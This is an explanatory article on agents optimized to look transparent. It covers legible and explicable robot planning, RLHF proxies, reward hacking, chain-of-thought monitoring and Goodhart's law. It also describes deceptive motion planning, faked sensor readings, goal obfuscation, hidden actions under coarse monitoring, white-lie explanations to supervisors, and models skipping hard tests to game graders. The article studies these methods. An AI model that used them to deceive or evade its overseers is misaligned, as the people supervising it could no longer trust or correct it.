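# AI agents optimized to look transparent: when appearance and intent come apart

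## What it means to optimize an observer's impression

Designers of robots and language models often make an agent's behaviour depend on the person watching it, so that people can follow what the agent is doing, work beside it and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a delivery robot might have to carry coffee from an office kitchen to a meeting room, where the shortest route runs through a storage area behind the lifts. The floor manager who supervises the robot does not know that it can open the storage doors. She expects it to come down the main corridor, and if it disappeared behind the lifts she would wonder whether it had broken down or was on another errand. The robot's planning program therefore picks the corridor, although that route takes a minute longer.

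That minute is a real loss of efficiency. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) models how a robot might choose plans as its supervisor's trust changes. In its model, the plan that fits the supervisor's expectations perfectly is the least efficient for the robot and the plan that ignores them is the most efficient, with compromises in between. The benefit to the manager is less clear. She doesn't have to puzzle over the robot's route, but a robot with quite different business in the meeting room would have taken the same corridor if its program also favoured expected routes, so she can't tell from the trip whether the robot is transparent or only looks that way.

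The manager here is the observer, the person or program that watches an agent and forms beliefs about its goal, plan or results. The agent can be a robot, or a language model that writes answers or runs commands on a computer. To choose the corridor for the manager's sake, the planning program needs some representation of what she knows, expects and can see, which researchers call an observer model. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on planning, lists what an observer model can include: the goals, abilities and rewards that the observer ascribes to the agent, the part of the agent's behaviour that the observer can see, and how much planning the observer can do. A designer can keep an observer model in mind without building it into the agent, and training on thousands of human ratings can produce one without anybody writing it down.

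### Legible, explicable and predictable behaviour

Roboticists have several words for behaviour that suits an observer, and for years they used them in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the terms using a small grid, where a robot moves from cell to cell and cannot go backwards. Legible behaviour lets an observer quickly work out which of several goals the agent has. Suppose the observer sees three cells that might be the robot's destination. A route is legible if its first step reveals the destination, but not if all three cells remain possible for the first few steps, even if the robot ends in the right place.

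Now suppose the observer knows the destination. She expects the robot to head straight for it, so the straight route is explicable, meaning close to what she expects given the goal. But the robot may have a good reason to swing wide. In the survey's drawing, it has an arm that sticks out and might hit a wall. The observer doesn't know about the arm, so the wide route looks like a mistake to her. If several routes to the destination are equally short, she also may not know which one the robot will take. Behaviour is predictable when its beginning leaves the observer with few possible continuations, ideally one.

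A plan can have one of these properties without the others. Several short routes may all be explicable while only one is predictable, and the odd route round the wall is easy to predict once the robot has set out on it. Explicability and predictability both assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, but according to the survey, the goal she knows may not be the real one. The agent could be pursuing a different goal and reach the expected one along the way. Even legibility only narrows down a list of goals the observer has drawn up, and the real goal may be missing from that list.

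An agent should be called transparent to an observer when her beliefs about it are true and would have been different had its intent been different. The survey treats "transparent" as a synonym for "legible," which means less.

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) restates the definitions in terms of what the observer comes to believe. The observer weighs several hypotheses about the agent, the last being that the agent is something she hasn't thought of. Legible behaviour raises the probability she gives to the truth. Explicable behaviour keeps that last hypothesis improbable, which is a different aim, because she may be settling on one of the wrong hypotheses. Sreedharan and colleagues compare explicable behaviour in such cases to a white lie, meant only to ease the interaction. They add that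 the observer cannot tell whether the behaviour is leading her to a true or false conclusion. Their basic set-up also assumes that she does not expect the agent to be modelling her.

### Raters, graders and monitors

With language models, the observer is often a person paid to compare answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what such raters prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model towards the ones that score well. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". Developers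 want good answers, but as a proxy they measure and optimize whether raters, or a model of raters, like the answers.

A grader is any program or model that turns an agent's output into a training reward or an evaluation score, such as a reward model or a script that tests code. Reward hacking means scoring high with the grader without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes it as a persistent failure of language models that can run code and edit files. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that marks every difficult test as one to skip. A narrow habit that training happened to reward is enough to cause this behavior, even without a plan to deceive anybody.

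Explanations have the same problem. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes sound explanations from satisfying ones. Suppose a bank's system says it refused a loan because the applicant had no collateral. If that explanation is sound, providing collateral should reverse the refusal. But users may be just as satisfied with a misleading explanation that matches what they want to hear. The book therefore warns against systems that simply learn which explanations make people happy.

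Many current language models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. To an observer, it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. A monitor is a person or model that reads an agent's actions or chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. Reading the chain of thought has often worked. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models that exploit a flaw in their reward function frequently state this in their reasoning. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour or, in the definition that *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts, how accurately the monitor predicts a given property of the agent's actions.

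That definition doesn't mention tidy prose. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains every step needed for the answer. It treats whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning as a separate question. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) set out five conditions for monitoring to work. The model must need the text for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must match the computation behind the answer, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must work better than watching the actions alone. The newest models are making monitoring harder. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that monitorability dropped substantially for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and a milder warning from Google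 DeepMind about Gemini 4 Argon, whose reasoning remains readable.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The same worry underlies all these cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A rater's approval may track the quality of answers quite well until a developer trains a model to win approval.

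*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional variant, picking whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors, so the winners are on average worse than their scores suggest. In the extremal variant, strong selection leads to unusual cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, somebody acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal or breaks the link between them, as when a teacher raises students' marks by altering them. In the adversarial variant, another agent exploits the metric for its own goals, like the people in colonial India who are said to have bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

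How much harm follows depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies a simple model in which the measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a worse result. Checking that approval and quality go together across ordinary cases does not rule this out.

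The adversarial variant once seemed a remote concern for language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a set of experiments on training against reward models, did not study it because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. The paper cautioned that its results might not hold for models that could. By 2026, Højmark and colleagues could point to several frontier models that, partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward.

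### Three questions for every case

Three questions help to tell an agent that informs its observer from one that only makes a good impression.

1. Does the observer's belief become truer?
2. Would an agent with a different intent have looked different?
3. Does the agent behave the same when nobody watches?

An observer can be right by luck, and the question about a different intent is there to catch that. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how. Take a supervisor who thinks that 90% of robots share her goal. Of those, 95% take the route she expects. Of the robots with some other goal, only 20% do. She watches a robot take the expected route, and her confidence that it shares her goal becomes

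(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.855 / 0.875 ≈ 98%.

The route is good evidence because the two kinds of robot take it at different rates. An unexpected route would also have been evidence, and would have lowered her confidence to 36%.

Suppose the designers of the other robots optimize for looking expected too, so that those robots also take the route 95% of the time. The calculation then gives 0.855 / 0.950, or exactly 90%, which was her estimate before she watched the robot. Her estimate also stays at 90% if the robot strays from the route, since both kinds now stray equally often. She is still right about nine robots in ten, but only because of the mix of robots in the building.

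This assumes that she knows about the change. If nobody tells her, she will keep using the old figures and arrive at 98% each time. Of the robots she is 98% sure about, one in ten now has another goal, up from about one in forty-four. Nothing she sees would alert her, because each robot does what she expects.

Optimizing for an observer can also help her. Suppose that designers make every robot legible, so that most robots with other goals turn off early and only 2% of them stay on the expected route. Seeing a robot take that route then raises her confidence that it has the expected goal to about 99.8%. Both designs shape behaviour around what she will think, but legible planning makes a robot's behaviour reflect its actual goal, so she can distinguish robots with different goals, while optimizing to look expected makes them all take the same route.

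Observing a model's behaviour may still not reveal which objective it is pursuing. As Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, a model that pursues the grader's judgment and a model that pursues the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In the robot example, both take the route equally often, and watching more graded behaviour of the same kind will not distinguish them. Something has to change so that the two objectives lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, always placed at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looks the same as seeking the coin until somebody moves it. More generally, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*,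 derive bounds on what past behaviour alone can reveal about how an agent will act in a new environment, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

Removing the observer is one such change, and often matters most in practice, because people stop watching agents they trust. An agent may behave differently when unobserved for harmless reasons. At night, with no manager to confuse, the coffee robot might well take the short cut through the storage area and deliver the coffee a minute sooner. It would be worrying if the robot went somewhere other than the meeting room when the corridor was empty.

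## Robot behaviour that reveals a goal, and the same method used to hide it

A planner that makes a robot's goal legible has to predict what an observer will conclude from each movement. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes such a planner for a robot clearing a dining table with a human helper. Two objects remain. The robot reaches for one, and the helper should take the other. If the objects are close together, a hand moving straight to its target could be going for either one during much of the reach, so the helper has to wait.

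To take the object on the right, the planner swings the robot's hand further right than necessary, so the helper can soon rule out the object on the left. This makes the movement less predictable, since anyone who already knew the target would have expected a straight reach. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) had found in experiments that the two properties can conflict.

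### How the planner models the observer's guess

The planner's observer model takes an assumption from psychology, that people expect others to act efficiently. For each possible goal, the observer considers how efficient the movement so far would be as a way of getting there. Let S be the hand's starting position, Q its present position and C[S→Q] the cost of the movement between them. V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to goal G. The observer then gives G the probability

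P(G | movement so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

Here P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The cost of the motion so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, leaving V_G(S) − V_G(Q), the progress the hand has made towards each object.

Suppose, for simplicity, that cost is just distance, and that both objects are 10 units from the hand and equally likely. The hand moves 2 units straight towards the object on the right. It is now 8 units from that object and, because the two are close together, 8.5 from the other. It has made 2 units of progress towards one and 1.5 towards the other, so the probability of the right-hand object is

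e^2 / (e^2 + e^1.5) ≈ 62%.

If the hand moves the same 2 units but swings out to the right, it ends up 8.3 units from the right-hand object and 9.4 from the left-hand one. It has made slightly less progress towards its target but much less towards the alternative, so the probability rises to e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.6) ≈ 75%.

The helper benefits most from knowing early, so the planner scores a whole movement by averaging this probability over time, with more weight on the beginning:

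Legibility = ∫ P(G_R | movement up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G_R is the robot's real goal, and f(t) could be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. The path doesn't always end up curved. If three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the straight path is already the most legible, because bending either way would suggest that the robot was reaching for a neighbouring object.

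### The limit on exaggeration

With two objects, swinging further from the wrong one always raises the score a little, however long the detour becomes, so the optimizer has no stopping point. A real person would not keep growing more certain, and might decide that the robot was broken or was reaching for neither object. The formula cannot represent these possibilities because it divides all the probability between the two objects. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the planner raise the score only while the path's inefficiency stays below a limit, β.

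To find out where the limit should be, the researchers made videos of a dot moving towards one of two targets. One path was fully predictable, and the other six had limits that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video and stopped it as soon as they felt sure of the target. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. Every path with a limit of 20 or above scored significantly higher than the predictable one. The average score was highest at a limit of 40, even though paths with looser limits rated higher on the model's measure of legibility.

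Dragan and Srinivasa had expected people to do worse at the loosest limits, but the scores did not fall significantly. But they noticed that people watching the most exaggerated paths either guessed at the very start or waited until the end, so the measure could not show confusion in between. In a follow-up study, 90 people watched only the first half of a path, named the target and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence was higher at a limit of 40 than at 320 or on the predictable path. (The p-value printed for the key comparison, 0.45, would not be significant, but it does not fit the test statistic and is probably a misprint.) There was much clearer evidence that people who saw the most exaggerated path believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither target (p < 0.001).

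This is a small-scale example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The limit keeps the planner within the range where the observer model works, but it doesn't fix the model, and the designers had to test people to find the limit. It may also be hard to carry over to other robots. Dragan and Srinivasa did not know which movements of a seven-joint arm people would find efficient, so the formula's measure of efficiency was partly a guess.

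### Deceptive motion from the same model

A planner that can compute which movement will lead an observer to the right goal can also compute which will lead her away from it. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, kept the observer model and reversed the objective, so that the planner minimizes the probability of the actual goal:

minimize ∫ P(G_actual | movement up to t) dt

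With two objects, this is the same as maximizing the probability of the wrong one. In the example above, a hand reaching for the right-hand object would first swing left, and after 2 units the observer would give its real target a probability of 25%.

People deceive in much the same way. When Dragan and colleagues asked six volunteers to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot, 67% of the drawings exaggerated the movement towards a wrong target. Others switched between the targets or stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. The planner can produce all three kinds of path by changing what it optimizes. In a test with 313 people, exaggeration deceived best, followed by ambiguity. Surprisingly many people who saw the ambiguous path were very confident that the robot was heading for one of the targets, when it was moving straight up the middle.

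The method also worked on a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. People fooled by the feint often explained away the arm's change of direction, for example by supposing that it was adjusting its angle. In a small game, 12 people tried to grab whichever bottle the robot was reaching for before it got there. After two honest practice rounds, the robot feinted. Seven people thought the deception was intentional. The other five did not, and three of them attributed the odd movement to the way the arm was built. The group's ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell significantly.

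A robot that always feints soon stops fooling people, because with two targets the observer can pick the other one. Dragan and colleagues tested this with 51 people over six rounds, showing them after each guess where the robot actually went. Feinting fooled everybody in the first round but had lost much of its effect by the sixth. A robot that feinted in the first round and then chose at random between feinting and moving legibly, so that its movement revealed its target, caused more wrong guesses overall than one that always feinted or one that stayed ambiguous. The rounds in which it moved legibly kept people believing what its movements suggested. Dragan and colleagues expected this advantage to fade over a much longer series, until people trusted the movement about half the time.

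### Observers who keep every possible goal in mind

The people in these experiments saw the whole movement and had to guess where it would end. In longer tasks, an observer may see only traces of what the robot does. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, wrote a planner for this situation. Their observer knows what the robot can do and which goals it might have, but receives only sensor readings, and different actions can produce the same reading.

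Her belief is a set of states that the world might be in. When a reading arrives, she takes each state in the set, considers every action the robot could perform there, and keeps the resulting states that would have produced that reading. If b is the old set and o the new reading, the updated set is

b′ = { s′ : some action a leads from a state s in b to s′, and a and s′ together produce o }

This observer does not care about efficiency. However roundabout a plan is, she considers it possible as long as it fits the readings.

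The planner tracks the observer's belief set while it searches for a way to reach the robot's real goal, and it accepts a plan only if the final set passes a test. The set must be consistent with at most j of the candidate goals for a j-legible plan, and with at least k for a k-ambiguous plan. The algorithm is the same in both cases except for this test and the estimate that guides the search.

In one of their examples, a robot can assemble a chair from a seat, a back and legs, or a table from a top and legs. The sensor reports what type of part the robot is holding. If the robot is building a chair and needs to make that clear, it can start with the seat or the back, since a table has neither. Starting with the legs would leave both goals possible for a while. Once the observer has seen legs, a seat and a back but no table top, only a finished chair fits the readings, and the plan passes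 the test for j = 1.

If the robot starts with the legs, the seat and the back will still reveal later that it is building a chair. To hide the chair, it also has to pick up a table top and put it down again. If the sensor doesn't show whether the robot attached a part or only held it, the readings fit a finished table as well as a finished chair. A robot building a table could produce the same readings by picking up a seat and a back it didn't need, so the plan passes the test for k = 2.

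Such detours, which Kulkarni and colleagues call "time-wasting" actions, are typical of plans that hide a goal. In 15 block-stacking problems, ambiguous plans produced an average of 9.3 readings and legible plans produced 6.9. Legible plans were sometimes impossible, and the planner found none for 3 of the problems.

They also ran both kinds of plan on a physical robot that had to put sugar, not salt, into a cup. In the legible version, the robot gets a person's attention by asking them to pass the labelled sugar container, then pours sugar from it. In the obfuscated version, it distracts the person by asking them to stir, and pours sugar from an unlabelled container.

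### Unsure or wrong

An obfuscating plan can leave this observer unsure, but it can't make her certain of something false. Her set of possible states includes the real one at the start. At every step, the robot's real action leads from the real state to a new one and produces the reading she receives, so her updated set always includes the new state. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, use this argument to prove that if only one candidate goal remains at the end, it is the true one.

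The proof holds only if the real goal is on the observer's list and she knows everything the robot can do. The 2018 planner allows "pretend" actions, in which the robot emits a sensor reading without doing anything. An observer who knows about these actions will account for them and stay unsure. If she doesn't know about them, the robot could fake the readings of a chair being built, and she would wrongly rule out every other goal.

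An observer who does not assume that a robot moves efficiently would learn nothing from seeing its hand swing to the right across the dining table, because the hand could still turn back to the left. She would know the target only when the hand arrived. The helper in Dragan and Srinivasa's model learns it sooner because she assumes that the robot is moving efficiently, and the deceptive planner exploits that assumption. Any observer who learns from a partial movement has to treat some explanations as less likely than others, so a robot with a good model of her can choose movements that favour a wrong explanation.

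*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) distinguishes two ways of deceiving an observer who reasons like this. In its example, a convoy is taking an important person to one of five destinations, and a watcher will send an assassin ahead once the destination is clear. Dissimulation, or "hiding the real", makes some other destination look at least as likely as the real one. The watcher then doesn't know where to send the assassin, though she may guess correctly. Simulation, or "showing the false", makes a wrong destination look strictly more likely than the real one, so the assassin goes to the wrong place. (Chakraborti and colleagues swap the two labels in their survey.) The observer who keeps every goal that fits the readings can be deceived only by dissimulation.

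Masters and Sardina's watcher compares the distance left to each destination with the distance from the start, much as the helper does at the table. They use this to calculate how long a deception can last. Let a be the distance from the start to the real destination, b the distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two. Consider a point on the road between them, x from the real destination and c − x from the decoy. The watcher finds both equally likely there if

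x − a = (c − x) − b, so x = (c + a − b) / 2.

If both destinations are 10 km from the start and 6 km apart, x is 3 km. Once the convoy is closer than 3 km to its real destination, this watcher will judge that destination more likely than the decoy, whatever route the convoy took. With several decoys, the limit is the smallest such distance.

On 50 route problems taken from computer-game maps, a planner deceived the observer up to that limit by avoiding every point where the real destination looked the most likely. Its routes were only 15% longer than the shortest path. Driving to a decoy first and then to the real destination kept up the deception just as long, but made the routes 74% longer. Some shortest paths were deceptive without any planning. On 78% of them, the real destination did not yet look the most likely a tenth of the way to the limit.

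These results assume an automated watcher that doesn't account for deception and judges only by the convoy's present position. Masters and Sardina point out that a person who saw the convoy reach the decoy without stopping would conclude that it was headed somewhere else, while the automated watcher would continue to identify the decoy as the destination for some distance afterwards.

### Friendly and hostile observers at once

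A single plan can inform one observer and confuse another. In the 2019 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues describe a truck that has to deliver two of four packages. Two of the four are at factory A and the others are at factory B. A friendly observer and a hostile one both know this, but neither knows which pair the truck will deliver. The friendly observer can look up barcodes that show which factory each loaded package came from, while the hostile observer cannot tell the packages apart.

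If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friendly observer still has four possible pairs to choose from. If it takes both from factory A, she knows the pair, while the hostile observer still has all six possibilities. The planner looks for the largest gap between the two, which it measures as

(goals open to the hostile observer − goals open to the friendly one) / (number of candidate goals − 1).

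Loading both packages at factory A gives (6 − 1) / 5 = 1, the best possible score. This works only because the observers have different sensors and the planner knows what those sensors are. With identical sensors, the hostile observer would learn everything the friendly one did.

### What the method guarantees

More recent planners are more general, but the designer still chooses what the observer should believe. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes a legible agent that earns more reward the closer the observer's belief comes to an "ideal belief", which puts all the probability on the agent's actual objective. If a designer put a false objective in the ideal belief instead, the same method would produce plans that mislead the observer.

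If the designer makes the robot's motion signal its true goal, and the model of the observer is accurate, the observer's belief about the goal becomes more accurate early in the movement. A robot with the other goal would have swung the other way. With nobody watching, the robot would probably reach straight for the object, which is as harmless as the coffee robot's short cut. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare legible motion to handwriting, which people make clearer when writing for others than when writing in a diary.

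The planner can also help designers catch unintended deception. Dragan and colleagues note that a robot that can generate deceptive motion can also measure how misleading its ordinary movements are, and avoid the worst of them.

However, the observer cannot tell from the movement which objective the designer chose. A legible robot reaching for the object on the right begins by swinging to the right, and so does a deceptive robot reaching for the object on the left. Suppose both objects are equally likely targets, and 90% of robots are legible while the rest always feint. When a robot swings to the right, there is a 90% chance that it will take the right-hand object, however wide the swing. If half the robots feint, the chance is 50%, and the observer can only guess the target until the hand turns back or arrives. To know how far to trust the swing, she needs other information, such as the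 planner's code or a record of where the robot's earlier reaches ended.

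## A rescue robot that follows the expected plan or explains its own

Unlike the helper at the dining table, a supervisor who sets a robot's task knows its goal, but she may be wrong about the conditions the robot will face. Researchers at Arizona State University have studied this problem with a search-and-rescue robot that works inside a damaged building while a human commander directs it from outside. Both start with a map drawn before the disaster. Since then rubble has blocked some passages and falling walls have opened others, and only the robot has seen the changes.

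*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a demonstration in which this robot has to photograph a particular spot. It can't take the route the commander expects because rubble blocks a passage. Another route looks sensible on her map, but the robot would have to clear other rubble on the way. The quickest route runs through gaps where walls used to be. The commander's map still shows those walls, so the robot's best plan looks impossible to her.

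### Following the expected plan

Sreedharan and colleagues score a plan's explicability by its distance from the nearest plan that the observer expects. They add a minus sign so that a higher score means a less surprising plan:

E(π) = −min D(π, π′)

Here π is the robot's plan, π′ is any plan the observer expects, and D measures how far apart two plans are. The planner looks for the highest-scoring plan that the robot can actually carry out.

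Designers can choose D to suit the task. It could compare the costs of two plans, for example, or the actions in them. Suppose D counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, and the commander expects four moves and a photograph. A robot that does exactly this scores 0. If it also has to clear some rubble, it scores −1. If it replaces the four moves with three different ones, it scores −7, although it finishes sooner.

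Often nobody knows exactly what the observer expects. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes a way to learn it. People mark each action in a robot's plans as expected or unexpected, and a plan's score is the share of its actions marked as expected. A regression on three measures of distance between plans then lets the planner predict how people would score a new plan. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues warn that people asked what they expect may instead say what they would like. They also doubt that a model learned from a crowd will fit any particular supervisor.

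The score depends on what the observer expects, whether or not she is right. The 2017 paper gives a playful example in which a Mars rover meets a Martian. After an update, the rover can carry all its samples at once, but the Martian has been spying on it and still believes in the old limits. The Martian also thinks the rover has to collect and transmit soil and rock data before it can take a picture. Once in position, the rover needs only one action to take the picture, but it performs six to match the Martian's expectations. The Martian is not alarmed, but has now seen another example that seems to confirm its outdated beliefs.

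### Explaining the best plan

The robot can instead change what the commander expects. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, describes explanation as "model reconciliation", which means bringing the observer's model of the task closer to the robot's until the robot's plan makes sense to her. The robot keeps its best plan, π*, and looks for a set of corrections, ε, such that

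cost of π* in her corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in her corrected model.

The robot could achieve this by sending her its whole model, but that would take a lot of bandwidth and she would have to read it all. It therefore looks for the smallest set of corrections that works. In the demonstration it needs three. It tells her that two passages marked closed on her map are now open, so its route is possible, and that one marked open is now blocked, so the route she had in mind won't work.

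These corrections make the commander's beliefs more accurate, but following the expected route does not. She can also check them, for example by asking for a picture of the gap if she doubts that a wall has come down.

### Trading one against the other

Following expectations costs the robot time, and explaining costs bandwidth and attention. The 2017 paper introduces a planner called MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm), which chooses the plan and the explanation together. It minimizes

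|ε| + α × (C(π) − C*)

where |ε| is the number of corrections, C(π) is what the plan costs the robot, C* is the cost of the robot's best plan, and α is a weight that the designer sets. Whatever the planner chooses, the plan has to look optimal to the observer once she has heard the corrections.

Suppose the route through the fallen walls takes 6 minutes and the route that requires clearing rubble takes 11. The quick route needs three corrections and no extra time, so its total is 3. The slow route needs only one correction, that the passage on the expected route is blocked, but it takes 5 extra minutes, so its total is 1 + 5α. If α is 0.2, the slow route has the lower total, 2, and the robot clears the rubble. If α is 1, the slow route's total is 6, so the robot takes the quick route and explains itself. The choice switches at α = 0.4.

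To find the best combination, MEGA starts from the observer's model and corrects one item at a time. For each partly corrected model, it works out which plan would look best to her and how good that plan would be for the robot. It stops when the plan that looks best to her is also the best one for the robot. Every step requires solving a new planning problem, so the search slows down quickly as the models diverge. On six test problems with two differences between the models, it took at most 46 seconds. With ten differences, the slowest search took more than an hour and a half.

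Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati also had 27 people play the commander. The players saw a route on a map that might be out of date, and earned points for judging correctly whether it was the best one. They could give up a few points to get an explanation. On average, the robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that needed no explanation had a cost of 16, and compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Players asked for explanations less often when a plan was already the best one on their own map, but still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the penalty for wrong answers and partly to the effort of finding the best route on a map.

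The compromise plans can mislead the commander even though the robot's only statement is true. When the robot reports the one blocked passage and then clears the rubble, she wrongly believes that it is taking the best route left, but it knows of a quicker one. If she later has to send a medic to the same spot, she won't know about the gaps in the walls.

### What an expected plan can hide

Chakraborti and colleagues note in their survey that an agent with a different goal may still follow the expected plan. A rescue robot could photograph the spot as instructed while its real purpose was to map the building for somebody else. If the expected route also suited that purpose, the robot would get a perfect explicability score.

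An agent can also keep unexpected actions out of sight. Chakraborti and colleagues define a plan as explicable if it achieves the agent's goal and what the observer sees is consistent with some plan that makes sense to her. That plan need not be the one the agent carried out. If the commander sees the robot only as a dot on a map, the robot could force a locked door and still seem to be doing what she expected. Most research on cooperative robots has avoided this problem by assuming that the observer sees every action.

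Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that deliberately exploits such a gap, similar to the planners that hide a goal. The hostile observer already knows that the robot has to fetch a medical kit and treat a victim, but her coarse GPS readings can't distinguish between some of the paths. Of the two kits available, the robot picks the one it could have reached by several paths with the same readings, so she can't tell how it got there.

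Even a friendly commander may be less inclined to keep checking on a robot that never surprises her.

### White lies

MEGA can correct the commander's map only by removing something that is not on the robot's map or adding something that is, so everything the robot tells her is true according to its own map. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) point out in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* that if a designer drops this constraint, the robot can give explanations that are false according to its own map when they are shorter or easier to follow.

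In their example, a rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the way in several places. A teammate with the old map asks why the rescuer doesn't go straight through the door on the left. Mentioning one heap of rubble wouldn't justify the detour, because the teammate would think of another way round, so the rescuer would have to list every heap. The rescuer could explain the whole route in one statement by saying that the door was blocked, but that would be false.

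A planner could produce such lies without a new objective. The formula above counts the robot's corrections, so without the constraint the planner would choose one false statement over four true ones. Kambhampati also imagines a personal assistant that knows its user well and tells white lies to get the user to eat healthily.

To see what people thought of such behaviour, Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 online participants to imagine a rescue after an earthquake. In one group of 49, the participant and the teammate were both human. Another 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human teammate, and the remaining 48 imagined having a robot as their own teammate. Everyone rated statements such as "it is fine to provide this untrue information" on a five-point scale.

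People were split on whether it was acceptable to steer the search by telling a teammate that an area was clear when it wasn't, and few were neutral. It made little difference whether the teammate was a robot or would later find out. People were more willing to accept the white lie about the door, and about 60% approved when it was told to a robot. If the teammate was going to discover the lie, approval disappeared unless the teammate was a robot.

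Participants also considered a statement that was true but had played no part in the planning. The rescuer could say that the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map. This explains the detour, but the rescuer had worked out the route from individual passages and never thought about the blocks. Only 15% of the all-human group objected, and more than half approved. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation, and about 20 points higher when a robot received it.

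Such an explanation gives the teammate a true belief about the building but a false one about how the rescuer chose the route. The false belief may not matter if the teammate only needs to find the way. It matters more to a supervisor who wants to predict what a robot will do in the next building, because the robot may not apply the rule it gave as its reason.

The study shows what people say about a hypothetical rescue. Participants either took the part of a person who might mislead a teammate or judged a robot that did, and none were asked to imagine being deceived by a robot. People who had just learned that a robot had lied to them might well be less forgiving.

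Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the white lie with a doctor withholding bad news. The case for withholding it is that the patient may recover better, just as a rescue team may save more people if it spends less time talking. But they note that support for the practice has declined among doctors and patients. A patient who has not heard the truth can't properly consent to treatment, and patients who know that doctors lie may stop trusting them, so the lies stop working. Doctors and patients also share an understanding that the patient will regain independence when the treatment ends, which people who work with machines generally lack.

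### When being watched makes experts conform

Economists have studied a similar problem with human experts. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks when an employer is better off not seeing what an expert does. The expert has private information about the right decision and wants to appear competent. The employer always sees whether the decision turned out well, but may or may not see the decision itself.

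Prat's abstract worked example could describe a fund manager who can buy or hold. The market is equally likely to rise or fall, and the manager is equally likely to be good or bad. Nobody, including the manager, knows whether the manager is good. A good manager always recognizes when the market is about to rise, but does no better than guessing when it is about to fall. A bad manager does no better than guessing in either case.

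Suppose first that investors see only whether the decision was right. They think better of a manager who succeeds, so the manager does best by following the hunch. Good managers are then right 75% of the time and bad ones 50%, which averages to 5/8. A success raises the investors' confidence that the manager is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. (The paper prints 2/5 for a failure, but its other figures give 1/3.)

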